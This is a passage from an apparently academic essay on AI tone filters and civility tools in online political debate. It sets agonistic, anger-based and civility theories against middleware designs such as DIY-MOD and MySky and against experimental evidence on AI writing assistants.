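Mill thinks conflict helps people find the truth, but the political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks political conflicts have no correct answer. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) criticises Habermas and the American philosopher John Rawls for believing that fair procedures could lead citizens to a rational agreement. She argues that citizens of a democracy may all accept liberty and equality but interpret these values in conflicting ways, and that no neutral standard can decide between the interpretations.

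Any consensus is therefore temporary. It reflects who holds power at the time, and it always excludes someone. People who present it as what reason requires hide this exclusion and avoid responsibility for it. Suppose an AI summarises 500 comments and the council then announces that residents agree on "a balanced approach to access". The shopkeeper still loses the ten o'clock delivery, and the announcement makes it harder to see that the council chose one group's interests over another's.

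Mouffe's alternative, agonistic pluralism, depends on the difference between an enemy, whom people want to destroy, and an adversary, whose ideas they fight while accepting the adversary's right to defend them. She argues that democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries and give people's passions an outlet instead of trying to keep those passions out of public life. She predicts that if all the parties sound alike, citizens will become apathetic or attach their passions to identities that leave less room for compromise.

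Defenders of deliberation can accept much of this. Gutmann and Thompson expect citizens to go on disagreeing after they have exchanged reasons. Mouffe's prediction about apathy is also a causal claim that she supports with theory, not data. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the people whom an opponent contradicted were the least willing to talk again, so conflict can also put people off politics. But the experiment involved one short conversation with a chatbot, and Mouffe is writing about whole party systems.

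Her argument does little to defend insults. She describes politics as a way of "domesticating hostility", and a person can fight an idea fiercely without calling its supporters idiots. It does count against a tool that turns "I will fight this closure" into "I have some concerns about this closure", or one that reports agreement where none exists. Such a tool changes the person's stated position, so it fails the ideal of removing only roughness of tone.

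Mouffe would also set different limits on debate than a toxicity score does. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, the contest excludes people who reject its shared democratic basis. The polite resident who wants to deny foreign-born neighbours any say in Mill Street challenges that basis, unlike the furious shopkeeper.

### Anger as a fitting response

Neither Mill nor Mouffe shows that a rough tone has value in itself. The strongest argument that it does starts from anger at injustice. The Black American poet and activist Audre Lorde (1981) makes it in *The Uses of Anger*, a speech to the National Women's Studies Association. She recalls a white woman at a conference who asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly, or the woman would be unable to hear her. Lorde asks whether her manner kept the woman from hearing, or the threat that the woman's own life might have to change.

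Audre Lorde holds that anger is "loaded with information and energy". It can show listeners that they have wronged someone, and putting it into words helps the angry person tell allies with serious differences from enemies. She thinks people who turn away from anger give up the chance to learn these things.

Lorde defends anger, which arises between equals and aims at change, but not hatred, which aims at destruction. She wants people to express their anger precisely, and she asks listeners to attend to what is said at least as hard as they defend themselves against how it is said. In her account, listeners have to get past the tone themselves. A reader-side tool would do that for them, so Lorde might say that Tom has learned nothing from it.

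*The Aptness of Anger* (2018), by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, begins with a 1965 debate between James Baldwin, the Black American writer, and the conservative William F. Buckley. Buckley conceded that Black Americans had suffered terrible wrongs but warned that their anger would only hurt them. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique. She grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be the right response.

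She compares anger with disappointment. People who are disappointed wish something had gone differently, but people who are angry see a violation of how things ought to be. She describes anger as apt, or fitting, only if:

- the thing that provokes it is a real moral violation;
- the angry person knows about the violation;
- that violation is what makes the person angry;
- the anger is in proportion to it.

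Srinivasan suggests that apt anger has a value of its own, much as the ability to appreciate beauty does. A person who knew that the world was unjust and did everything morality required, but felt nothing about it, would lack something. Victims of injustice must often choose between anger that fits their situation and behaviour that might improve it. She calls having to make this choice "affective injustice", a second wrong on top of the first.

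Martha Nussbaum and Glen Pettigrove, philosophers who defend versions of the critique, reply that anger alienates possible allies and makes conflicts worse. Pettigrove adds that it clouds judgment, and Nussbaum argues that it normally includes a wish for payback. Srinivasan answers that angry people often want recognition instead. For example, someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the hurt rather than suffer in return. She also says that critics need to explain why the usefulness of anger should always outweigh its aptness.

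Srinivasan argues that for anyone who has not learned to be angry calmly, raising the voice or grimacing is part of being angry, so telling them they may feel anger but not show it permits something they cannot do. She is answering almost exactly what a defender of tone filters might say, that people may feel as angry as they like as long as they don't write angrily. In an interview, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), she adds that non-violent movements do teach their members to be angry without the usual signs, but that this takes a lot of discipline and is easier in a group.

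Srinivasan's answer is weaker for writing than for speech. The shopkeeper can shout at the screen, type the word "clowns" and still accept a calmer draft a minute later, so a tool that suggests changes to the writer doesn't require the shopkeeper to feel anger without expressing it. Her answer is stronger against tools that rewrite messages for the reader. Srinivasan thinks that an angry person is also asking other people to recognise the wrong. If Tom's browser turns the shopkeeper's fury into a mild remark, the shopkeeper has expressed the anger in full, but Tom doesn't receive the request to recognise the wrong.

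Aptness is hard to judge, however. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but points out that judging which anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. The shopkeeper's anger may be apt if the council promised the shops a say and then ignored them, but disappointment may be more fitting if it consulted them and decided against them. A classifier that reads one comment cannot determine which happened. Srinivasan says in the interview that not all anger is apt, and that apt anger can backfire without an organised movement to direct it.

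Much online hostility also does not meet her conditions. She requires that the wrong itself cause the anger, so an insult written to gain status does not qualify, even if a wrong occurred. Bor and Petersen found that status seeking is a common motive among hostile people.

In *Political Anger*, the philosopher Myisha Cherry (2022) suggests that debates about anger should distinguish between its different kinds and consider the burden that advice to moderate it places on angry people. One kind is anger at racism that aims at change, which Cherry elsewhere calls "Lordean rage". A tool that helps people soften their own posts makes moderating anger quicker, but the person with the grievance still has to do the adjusting.

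An ideal filter would leave unchanged much of what Lorde and Srinivasan want to protect. "I am furious that nobody asked the shops" insults no one, and Tom can learn from it that the shopkeeper is angry and why. But part of their argument still holds, because angry people don't always stop to describe their anger, and the roughness of a message can itself show how badly its writer has been hurt. Softening such a message removes information even if every argument stays. Experiments can measure how much readers lose.

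### Civility as a way to silence people

The last argument is that people demand civility selectively. Mill complained that they notice intemperate language mainly when it threatens the prevailing opinion. Lorde describes letters that accused her of standing in the way of trust when she spoke angrily about racism. Srinivasan notes that people have long told women that feminism would advance faster if they were less shrill, and that allies have warned gay and transgender activists against stridency. Calling people shrill or strident attributes their anger to their character, so listeners need not ask whether they have a reason for it.

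AI could make pressure to soften one's tone routine. *The reasonable person machine* (Freese, 2026) describes requests to make an email calmer or more professional as useful, and sometimes protective, but also as possible "automated self-policing". The wording a model offers as "reasonable" often resembles the language institutions prefer. When it does, the tool favours people who already write that way, even if no classifier flags the wrong comments.

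One reply is that a rule can be good even if people misuse it. Hostility also silences people, including politicians who speak less after receiving abuse. A filter that applied the same standard to the council leader and the shopkeeper would be fairer than an opponent who complains about tone only when losing the argument.

The political theorist Teresa Bejan takes seriously both the case for civility and the case for blunt disagreement. She draws on seventeenth-century religious quarrels, in which rulers and churches often treated dissenting speech as a breach of good manners. Her main example is Roger Williams, the founder of the colony of Rhode Island. Williams believed that many of his neighbours were damned and said so bluntly, but he wanted all of them, including Catholics, Jews and Muslims, to be free to live alongside him and argue back. Bejan calls his standard "mere civility". It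 requires only the minimum of manners needed to keep a disagreement going, so people don't have to respect each other's opinions or hide their contempt.

A demanding standard of civility gives people grounds to exclude anyone who seems disrespectful. Teresa Bejan's minimal standard, drawn from Roger Williams, allows harsh speech because its purpose is to keep opponents talking. But Williams and his neighbours had to live together, while strangers online can leave, so keeping them in the conversation may take more than minimal civility.

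Reddit's volunteer moderators seem to apply something close to Bejan's standard. Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, analyses interviews with 32 moderators who together oversaw 123 communities. Like deliberative theorists, the moderators valued civility and reasoned argument, but they did not value equal participation. They were willing to exclude people who acted in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly broke the rules and refused to put things right.

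According to Heitmayer, good online dialogue consists of keeping norms and repairing them after someone breaks them, for example through a warning or a temporary ban. In the thesis behind the study, *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, Goddard (2024) reports that the moderators cared less about a breach than about the intention behind it. A warning helped them judge that intention, since a person who had lost their temper could apologise or rephrase, while a person who wanted to cause trouble usually would not.

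The moderators are describing their own work, and they have an interest in presenting their decisions as fair. They can also use a judgment of "bad faith" to remove an unwelcome dissenter. Still, the interviews suggest that a conversation can remain good despite rude comments, provided that people have a chance to repair the damage.

An author-side suggestion gives the shopkeeper an early chance to reconsider the insult, because he or she sees that the word "clowns" may offend and decides whether to keep it. A reader-side rewrite takes away that chance, since the shopkeeper never learns that the insult caused trouble and Tom never finds out whether the shopkeeper would have taken it back. This objection would hold even if the filter removed only insults.

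## The view that readers should control their own filters

Some people would let each reader decide whether to soften hostile speech. They think there is no single answer to whether softening it helps debate, because readers differ in what they can bear and what they want to know. They consider a tone filter legitimate when the reader chooses it, can see it working and can switch it off, but they consider the same filter censorship when a platform imposes it on everyone.

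### Moderation and censorship

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moderation Is Different From Censorship*, defines moderation as a service to customers who don't want to see certain things, and censorship as a third party stopping a message that the sender wants to send and the receiver wants to receive. He argues that platforms confuse the two when they remove a post for everybody because it would upset some people.

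His simplest proposal is a setting called "see banned posts". A platform could keep banning the same posts and accounts, but anyone who turned the setting on would see them. More elaborate versions would have separate filters for harassment, sexual content and conspiracy theories, each with several strengths. Tom could then hide the shopkeeper's "clowns" comment from himself, but the website could not hide it from a neighbour who wanted to read it.

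Alexander concedes that some speech, such as bomb-making instructions or false ideas that people are eager to hear, may harm people other than its readers. Intolerant comments raise the same problem. Tom can hide the polite comment that would deny foreign-born residents a say in Mill Street, but that doesn't help those residents if his neighbours read it and agree.

### Middleware

Few readers can build a filter, so supporters of user control want independent groups and companies to provide filters. In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularised the name "middleware" for these services. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, quote the group's definition, "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". Fukuyama (2021), in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*,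 wants technology and regulation to move content selection from the platforms to competing middleware companies.

Fukuyama's main concern is political power. He told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress. Several critics replied that middleware would not stop toxic content and might increase it. One of them, Donovan (2021), supports more user control but thinks Fukuyama defines the problem too narrowly.

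In *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) argues that toxic speech is the central threat to American democracy, but that neither governments nor companies can legitimately suppress it when it is lawful. He asks anyone who trusts platforms with this job to imagine a partisan media tycoon in charge of Twitter. He would let platforms remove pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement, but he leaves open whether middleware should be able to block political posts or only label them. He does not discuss rewriting, which goes further than labeling because it changes what the author appears to have written.

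Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, supports middleware but lists four unsolved problems:

- Small providers may be unable to process so much data.
- Nobody knows how they would earn money.
- Judging new content in many languages is expensive.
- A provider that filters a user's feed may need to see posts that the user's friends shared privately.

An earlier scheme, planned by the Internet Content Rating Association, would have let people pick outside curators for their browsers, so that a churchgoer could subscribe to her church's list of blocked sites. It failed partly because the work was hard and unpaid, and no curators came forward.

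Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has put more of the idea into practice. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) describes a design that separates storing and indexing posts from judging them. Anyone can run a service that selects posts for a feed or a "labeler" that tags them, for instance as hate speech. Users choose which services to use and whether to hide labelled posts, see a warning or ignore the label. According to Hogg and colleagues, volunteers who run labelers have struggled with the number of requests, and disagreements have broken up some teams.

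Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 Bluesky feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two people who build tools for them. The creators are unpaid hobbyists who often lack the data and technical skill to improve their feeds. Most feeds select posts by keyword, which can catch a swear word but not contempt expressed in ordinary language.

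A newer feed called MySky scores posts for how constructive they are and for how likely the user is to engage with them. Its makers are Renée DiResta, who co-edited the middleware report, and Jonathan Stray, who led the ranking trial on Facebook, Reddit and X. Users can see the whole ranking process in a settings panel and change the weight of each score with a slider. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, report an audience of more than 60,000 people a day. MySky's makers say that no algorithm is free of values, so people should at least be able to inspect and change the ones that choose their posts.

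Platforms are also adding their own controls. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook now lets users add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot. Users choose subjects rather than tone, and Facebook still runs the system that carries out their requests. Outside tools also depend on the platform's permission. Block Together, which let Twitter users share lists of blocked accounts, closed after Twitter stopped letting people export the lists.

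### How DIY-MOD changes posts for one reader

Most of these services select, label or hide whole posts. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes DIY-MOD, or "do-it-yourself moderation", a browser extension that changes parts of a post instead. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built it and tested it on Reddit.

The researchers began by interviewing 12 people who had been distressed by ordinary posts. One woman had stayed offline for months after a miscarriage because she feared seeing pregnancy announcements. A veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder found all political content painful. Blocking the sources would have cut these people off from friends, news or support groups. All of them wanted direct control over what they saw, and they distrusted the platforms' own tools. One had found that TikTok's "show me less" option tended to bring more of the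 same.

To set up a filter, users describe in their own words what they want to avoid, or upload an example image. If the description is vague, like "political content", a chatbot may ask whether the filter should cover all politics or only certain subjects, such as civilian casualties. Users then rate how strongly the material affects them and choose whether the filter covers text, images or both, and whether it lasts a day, a week or indefinitely.

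After that, the process runs as follows:

1. The extension intercepts a batch of posts, usually 25, before the browser displays them, and sends them to a server.
2. An AI model compares each post with the user's filters. If one matches, the model predicts which changes would suit this user and keeps the best few, typically three.
3. The system makes those versions. It can blur words, rewrite a passage or cover the text with a warning. It can also blur part of an image, remove an object from it or redraw it as a painting.
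4. A model scores each version for how natural it looks, how well it keeps the original facts and how safe this user is likely to feel. It subtracts points for changes that trivialise a grave subject, such as a cartoon version of a war photograph.
5. The user sees the version with the highest score.

The first batch took about 5 to 15 seconds. In a sample that Rashed and Jahanbakhsh checked, all the text edits and about 89% of the image edits had worked. Every altered post carries a "Modified by DIY-MOD" badge, and the reader can click through to the original. Everyone else still sees the post as its author wrote it.

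Fifteen people then used DIY-MOD on their own Reddit feeds for about an hour while sharing their screens with the researchers. Their filters covered phobias and trauma, but also antisemitism, student loans and spoilers for a television series. They said they felt more in control, and one said "the ball now is in my court". They all considered the badges essential for telling altered posts from originals. Some half-joked that they were building their own echo chamber. One thought the tool's occasional mistakes were healthy, since nobody fully controls what they encounter in real life.

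When filtering text, the tool often covered the whole post with a warning. If a post was entirely about the subject a user wanted to avoid, a rewrite could not keep its meaning. Insults should be easier to handle, because a rude post usually has a subject apart from the insult.

Twelve of the participants later compared pairs of altered posts. They preferred the system's first choice over a close alternative about 79% of the time for text and 63% for images. Many disliked blurring because it made them curious about what was underneath. One disliked a seamless removal because it felt "like something is being hidden".

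These small studies of people with particular sensitivities did not measure what participants wrote to others on Reddit. They are better evidence that such a filter can work and that its users like it than that it improves debate. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh suggest that a political version could draw in readers who would otherwise avoid the subject, by softening antagonistic language or bringing out values that the reader and author share. But a tool that adds shared values to the shopkeeper's comment changes more than its tone, because it writes something on the shopkeeper's behalf.

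### The author's claim

Alexander's test is whether the sender and the receiver both want the message to pass. It does not cover messages that arrive reworded but still under the sender's name.

Readers have a good claim to do as they like on their own screens, since nobody has to read an insult. Tom could ignore the shopkeeper's comment, or ask a friend to summarize it, without anyone's consent. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point to legal scholars who defend a right not to listen, and argue that viewers may shape how they experience what others post. They accept that this can conflict with the poster's right to self-expression, and leave open when a change is an accommodation and when it distorts what the poster meant.

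The author's claim is strongest on attribution. If Tom's friend paraphrases the comment, Tom knows the words are his friend's. But if his browser shows an unmarked paraphrase under the shopkeeper's name, Tom is misled about what the shopkeeper wrote, and the shopkeeper can't correct it.

People care about how AI changes their writing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 writers how acceptable they would find various effects of AI on their text. Clearer writing averaged 80.8, but political stances that seemed more extreme averaged only 35.0. Most also disliked the idea that AI might change how readers saw their emotions. Yet the same writers routinely preferred the AI's text to their own and said it reflected their views. Consent is therefore imperfect even when authors see the wording, and they can't check it at all when the rewriting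 happens on the reader's side.

| | Who chooses the change | Whether the author can check it | Who reads the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion before posting | The author | Yes | Everyone |
| Private rewriting | One reader | No | That reader |
| Platform-wide rewriting | The platform | Only if the platform shows it | Everyone |

A suggestion gives the author the most control, provided the author can refuse it without penalty. Private rewriting can be acceptable without the author's consent if the tool marks the change and lets the reader see the original, as DIY-MOD does, because the reader then knows that the wording is the software's. This justification no longer holds when the reader copies the text elsewhere. If Tom pastes the softened comment into a letter to the council, the badge isn't copied with it, and he misquotes the shopkeeper, perhaps without remembering that the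 wording was changed.

Platform-wide rewriting needs the author's agreement. Once everyone sees the new version, it becomes the author's public statement, and even a reader who knows about the change may have no way to find the original. *Polite with AI*, a report from the German research centre L3S, describes a language model trained there to rewrite inappropriate arguments, and raises the question of whether a platform may do this without consent. The model can add or remove content across a whole argument, so it can change the author's case as well as its tone. A public rewrite silences the author, as removing the comment would, and also makes the author responsible for words they never chose.

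### Replies to words nobody wrote

Even a private, marked and voluntary filter affects other people in the thread. If Tom cheerfully answers the softened comment, the shopkeeper may take his reply for sarcasm. Tom and his neighbours have also read different versions of the post, which makes it harder for them to quote it to each other and argue about what it means.

Hogg and colleagues treat fragmentation as the most common criticism of middleware. Readers who choose their own sources and filters may see such different versions of events that they lack the shared information democratic debate needs. A platform can show a correction to everyone who sees a false post, but a correction from a middleware service reaches only the people who signed up for that service.

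Defenders can reply that platforms already give each person a different feed, and that many readers who can't soften a post will block its author and have no contact at all. The second point has some force for DIY-MOD's participants, several of whom had abandoned whole communities. But debate loses less when people see different posts than when they see different wording in the same post, because people who meet in a thread can still point to the same words.

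A filter could reduce the confusion by showing Tom the original whenever he starts a reply, or by telling other readers that he had answered a softened version. But showing him the original would expose him to the insult when he is most likely to return it, so the filter would give less protection to people who take part than to people who only read.

### Private comfort and public knowledge

People can learn something about a dispute from the anger it provokes. If the councillors voting on a street closure all filter their feeds, they may approve it in the belief that its opponents are only mildly concerned. Each councillor chose the filter freely, but much of the harm falls on shopkeepers. A reader's consent can justify the filter's effects on that reader, but not its effects on people who depend on the reader's judgment.

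Unfiltered threads don't give readers an accurate impression either. Lee and colleagues found that Americans greatly overestimate how many Reddit accounts post severely toxic comments, so a filter could bring a reader's impression closer to the truth or push it too far the other way. One remedy would be for the filter to report the anger without repeating the insults, for example by noting that it had softened 30 of 40 comments. Bouncer's list of removed posts already gives readers much of this information.

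Abuse is a harder case for reader-controlled filters. Hogg and colleagues point out that hiding harmful content from its target does little good if other people can still see it. If someone posts Tom's address and his filter removes it, strangers can find his house and he doesn't know it. A private tone filter should therefore show threats and personal information unaltered, perhaps with a warning.

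### Who sets the default

User control may also make little difference if people don't change the settings. In the first of their two Nextdoor trials, Grüning and Katsaros tested a filter that hid offensive comments unless members switched a post from "Filter Comments" to "All Comments". Members used the switch in under 1% of the instances in which it appeared, so whoever chose the default almost always decided what they saw. Members may have liked the filter, overlooked the switch or not cared enough to press it. Because the figure counts appearances of the switch rather than people, more than 1% of members may have used it at some point.

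Letting readers turn off a platform's filter does less to make the filter their own if few of them do so. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a "see banned posts" setting that would be off by default, and he allows that as many as 99% of people might never turn it on. He argues that it would still help those who want it. If people in China could reveal censored posts with one click, he argues, many would, and the government could no longer hide the facts from them. That is a good argument that such a setting limits the worst abuses, but public debate also depends on what most participants see, and most may never change the default.

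Few people will bother with tools they must find and set up themselves. MySky has 60,000 daily users on a network with more than 45 million users in total. Zhou and colleagues note that people mostly open their feeds for entertainment, which fits badly with the work of configuring them.

Regulators can make a user's choice last. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* that Australia plans to require platforms to let users set a chronological feed as their default. Such a feed would free readers from hidden ranking by tone, but it would also bring back any hostile posts that the ranking had pushed down. DiResta and Kramer also warn that it favours whoever posts most often. A platform could instead ask every new user to choose a tone setting before showing them anything. This would rely less on inertia, although the wording and order of the options could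 still influence the choice.

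## Does softer wording improve conversations between strangers?

Who controls a tone filter matters much less if gentler wording doesn't improve conversations. Several research teams have tested whether it does, usually by giving some people AI help while they write to strangers and having others write without it. Most of these experiments used author-side tools on platforms the researchers had built. The largest ran on Twitter, with more than 200,000 users.

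### An AI assistant in arguments about guns

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that Enríquez and colleagues cite in defence of civility tools. In October 2022, Argyle and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans through a survey company and asked whether US gun laws should be stricter, were about right or should be less strict. They paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who gave either of the other answers, and each pair discussed gun laws in an online text chat.

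In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. The assistant intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, then a message at every other turn, and suggested three ways to rephrase each one. The person could send a suggestion, edit one before sending it, or send the original. The partner received only the chosen version.

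Each alternative used a different technique. Suppose Tom had written that Mill Street should close because of the fumes, and the shopkeeper had typed "Nonsense, I need my deliveries." An assistant of this kind might offer:

- Restatement, which repeats the other person's point to show that the writer understood it: "You want the closure because of the fumes, but I need my deliveries."
- Validation, which accepts that other people may hold a different view: "I can see that the fumes worry you, but I need my deliveries."
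- Politeness, which changes only the manner: "I'm afraid I disagree, because I need my deliveries."

Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted about two thirds of the suggestions (1,798 of 2,742). Their text analysis covers 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, so the totals may count each suggestion twice, which would not change the rate. Politeness accounted for 40% of the accepted suggestions, and restatement and validation for 30% each. The accepted versions contained more positive emotion, hedging and signs of agreement than the originals, but the mix of topics stayed the same.

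After the chat, participants answered five questions about the quality of the conversation, such as whether they had felt understood, and four about democratic reciprocity, such as whether they respected the opinions of people who disagreed with them on guns. The partners of people who received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, and scored about 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. In chats long enough for four sets of suggestions, the partners' gain in reciprocity was about 6 points.

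The people who used the assistant did not rate their conversations any higher, probably because the suggestions aimed to make the other person feel understood. But they gained nearly as much in reciprocity as their partners. Neither group changed its views on gun policy more than people in unassisted chats did. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

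### From paired chats to hostile threads

The assistant offered suggestions whatever the tone of the message, so it often reworded messages that were not rude. The experiment therefore tested whether extra courtesy improves ordinary disagreement, not whether removing insults improves a quarrel. Most of the accepted suggestions also did more than soften the wording, because they used restatement or validation, which signal that the writer has listened. Since users chose among the three techniques themselves, the results can't show which one produced the gains.

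The conversations were also going well without the assistant. Their quality ratings averaged above 75 out of 100, which left limited room for improvement. Hostile threads leave more room, and Argyle and colleagues found some evidence that the assistant helped most when partners began furthest apart on gun policy. But they also contain more people who would refuse the suggestions.

The 6-point gain comes from the 698 participants, 44% of the total, whose chats ran to full length. The researchers compared them with people in unassisted chats of the same length, which is fair only if the assistant did not affect who stayed. Their checks supported that assumption. But the people who stayed may be more patient than those who left and respond better to courtesy.

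The setting also differed from a public thread in that each participant had one opponent, no audience and an invitation from a survey company to talk. The shopkeeper who calls Tom a clown is writing for the neighbours as well as for Tom, and may feel that restating Tom's point in front of them means losing the argument.

The experiment is good evidence that a disagreement goes better when one person shows some understanding of the other, but weak evidence about threads that begin with insults. It also suggests that any benefit would last only if people kept using the suggestions. Argyle and colleagues note that the effects of brief contact between opponents usually fade. A platform could offer suggestions at every post, but the experiment did not test whether people would keep accepting them.

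A gentler manner may do little without listening. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue a political issue, most of them with a chatbot that either debated them as an adversary or discussed the issue collaboratively. Among people who defended their own view, affective polarization fell by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion, and the difference was not statistically significant. Discussion worked better than debate only for people told to argue against their own view. However, an adversarial debate differs from an exchange of insults, and these participants had no human opponent to offend them.

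### Asking people to think again

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a simpler tool in *Reconsidering Tweets*. When a user tried to post a reply that Twitter's classifier rated as offensive, a box showed the text again and let the user edit it, delete it or post it anyway, without suggesting any wording. Before the trial, the researchers asked people to label 1,929 replies that would have triggered the box. For 95% of them, a majority of the five labellers called the reply toxic.

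The trial ran for six weeks in early 2021 and included 219,052 users, half of whom could see the prompt. Those users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. They sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 sent by users without the prompt. They did not send fewer replies overall, so the prompt did not drive them out of conversations.

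The fall was small partly because the prompt reached only some of the offensive replies. Twitter showed it to each user at most twice a day, and users wrote only about two qualifying replies each over the six weeks. The researchers also used the classifier to measure the result, so an insult disguised well enough to score below the threshold counted as a success.

Katsaros and colleagues found that prompted users wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and that their prompted tweets drew fewer offensive replies. This is the closest evidence from a real platform that softening a message makes the replies to it less hostile. Some of the drop in offensive replies may come from cancelled tweets, since unposted tweets get no replies.

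When first prompted, frequent offenders revised or cancelled their replies about as often as people who offended only once. But with each further prompt, users became more likely to post the original reply. A tool that shows the same message every time may lose much of its effect on the people who write the most offensive replies.

Shin and colleagues tested a more informative prompt. They had 421 Korean adults read a heated online discussion and write a comment, then gave them either general feedback or an AI model's score of how positive or negative the comment was. In all, 87 people (21%) revised their comments, and those who saw a score were more likely to do so. *AI-Mediated Communication for Civil Online Discussion*, a project page that appears to describe the same study, puts the difference at about 62% and lists "No Kids Zones", places that bar children, as one of the topics. People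 who disliked AI also responded to the score.

Shin and colleagues then showed the comments and discussions to 348 people who knew nothing about the feedback. These readers found the revised comments more positive. They also saw less conflict in discussions where comments had been revised after a score than in discussions with unrevised comments. They saw no such difference when the revisions followed general feedback. This evidence about bystanders is valuable because most studies of author-side tools measure only the writer or the direct partner.

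However, people chose whether to revise, and those who did may already have had milder views. A sentiment score is also a poor measure of rudeness. "I think the closure is a mistake" is negative but civil, so a writer who wants a better score may tone down disagreement instead of insults.

In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage intellectual humility, meaning that people acknowledge the limits of what they know. They consider civility only a minimum requirement for debate. Their 355 American participants wrote comments on abortion, climate change or immigration in a mock version of Reddit, where AI characters with opposing views replied. For about half the participants, a language model checked each comment before it appeared and suggested changes if it was not humble. Writers could refuse the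 changes.

The researchers scored each comment as arrogant (−1), neutral (0) or humble (1). The feedback raised people's average score by about a quarter of a point, and they posted as often as people without it. The feedback did not change how humble they considered themselves. Participants who met arrogant bots wrote more arrogantly, which fits the idea that hostility spreads through direct replies. Many of them quit because the conversation had become too toxic.

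The same language model flagged comments for revision and scored the result, so a participant who accepted its wording would score well even if a human reader noticed no humility. The model also flagged at least one comment from 170 of the 175 people in the feedback group, and a platform that interrupted nearly everyone might annoy its users. Participants knew they were talking to bots, and D'Alonzo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how they wrote.

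Automated tools do not necessarily reduce participation on real sites either, though the evidence is mixed. In *The AI Referee*, Kernell and Noh (2026) analysed 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source, from before and after it introduced two automated systems for flagging incivility. The share of uncivil comments fell after each system, both among users who had been uncivil before and among those who had not. The numbers of comments and commenters fell after the first system but rose after the second. These are before-and-after comparisons, so changes in the news may explain part of the fall or the rise.

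### When a whole group has AI help

In Argyle and colleagues' experiment, one person in each pair had an assistant. If a platform offered one to everybody, people would also read what other people's assistants had written. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 680 Americans in groups of five. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

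The researchers gave each group one of four tools, or none. With the feedback tool, people could ask for advice on a draft, such as how to clarify an argument or keep a balanced tone. The suggestion tool offered ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. The third tool let people chat with an AI model, and the fourth let them ask it for ways to start a conversation. The table compares each tool with no tool. The last column gives the average share of other group members that participants believed were using AI.

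| Tool | Ratings of others' comments | Ratings of replies received | Believed to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 13.8% |
| Chat | lower | lower | 38.9% |
| Conversation starters | lower | lower | 37.7% |
| Feedback on drafts | no clear change | lower | 39.1% |
| Suggested replies | no clear change | slightly higher | 43.6% |

Every AI tool made comments longer, and the conversation starters spread participation more evenly within groups. People with the chat or suggestion tool became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. But every tool led to more "dislike" reactions, and participants often found AI-written comments generic or robotic. Møller and colleagues think the tools lowered the quality of later conversation in a thread, even for people who did not use them.

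None of these tools was a tone filter, and a debate about oats is unlikely to provoke the hostility such a filter targets. The experiment still shows a drawback that Argyle and colleagues' design could not reveal. A suggestion that pleases one partner in a single chat may become tiresome when five people send similar ones. The suggested replies, which performed best, also made it easy to avoid conflict. People picked the agreeing version 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21%, and they favoured agreement more strongly when discussing basic income than cats.

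Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) report in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* that the effect of AI writing suggestions also depends on what the AI takes into account. Their 711 participants discussed a divisive subject in small chat groups for four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each round. Some received suggestions that stated their own position firmly. Others received suggestions that kept their position but acknowledged the rest of the group's views and looked for common ground.

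Huq and colleagues measured how strongly people were grouped with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. This measure fell by 0.135 among people whose suggestions took account of the group, significantly more than among people who wrote alone. It did not change significantly among people whose suggestions only argued for their own opinion. Few participants changed their minds, so the greater mixing came from people joining different groups.

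Most participants used the AI's wording for fewer than half their messages, and a quarter of those offered the group-minded suggestions never used it, but the messages they wrote themselves also became more positive. The researchers showed other participants a standing instruction to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone, which had no detectable effect on the sorting. People apparently need help with wording as they write, not just a reminder to be considerate. That supports Enríquez and colleagues' hope that AI can help people meet norms they already accept.

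But people made no changes to 96% of the suggestions they adopted, and those who were offered suggestions wrote fewer messages of their own. The tool therefore also spared them some of the effort that Enríquez and colleagues want to preserve.

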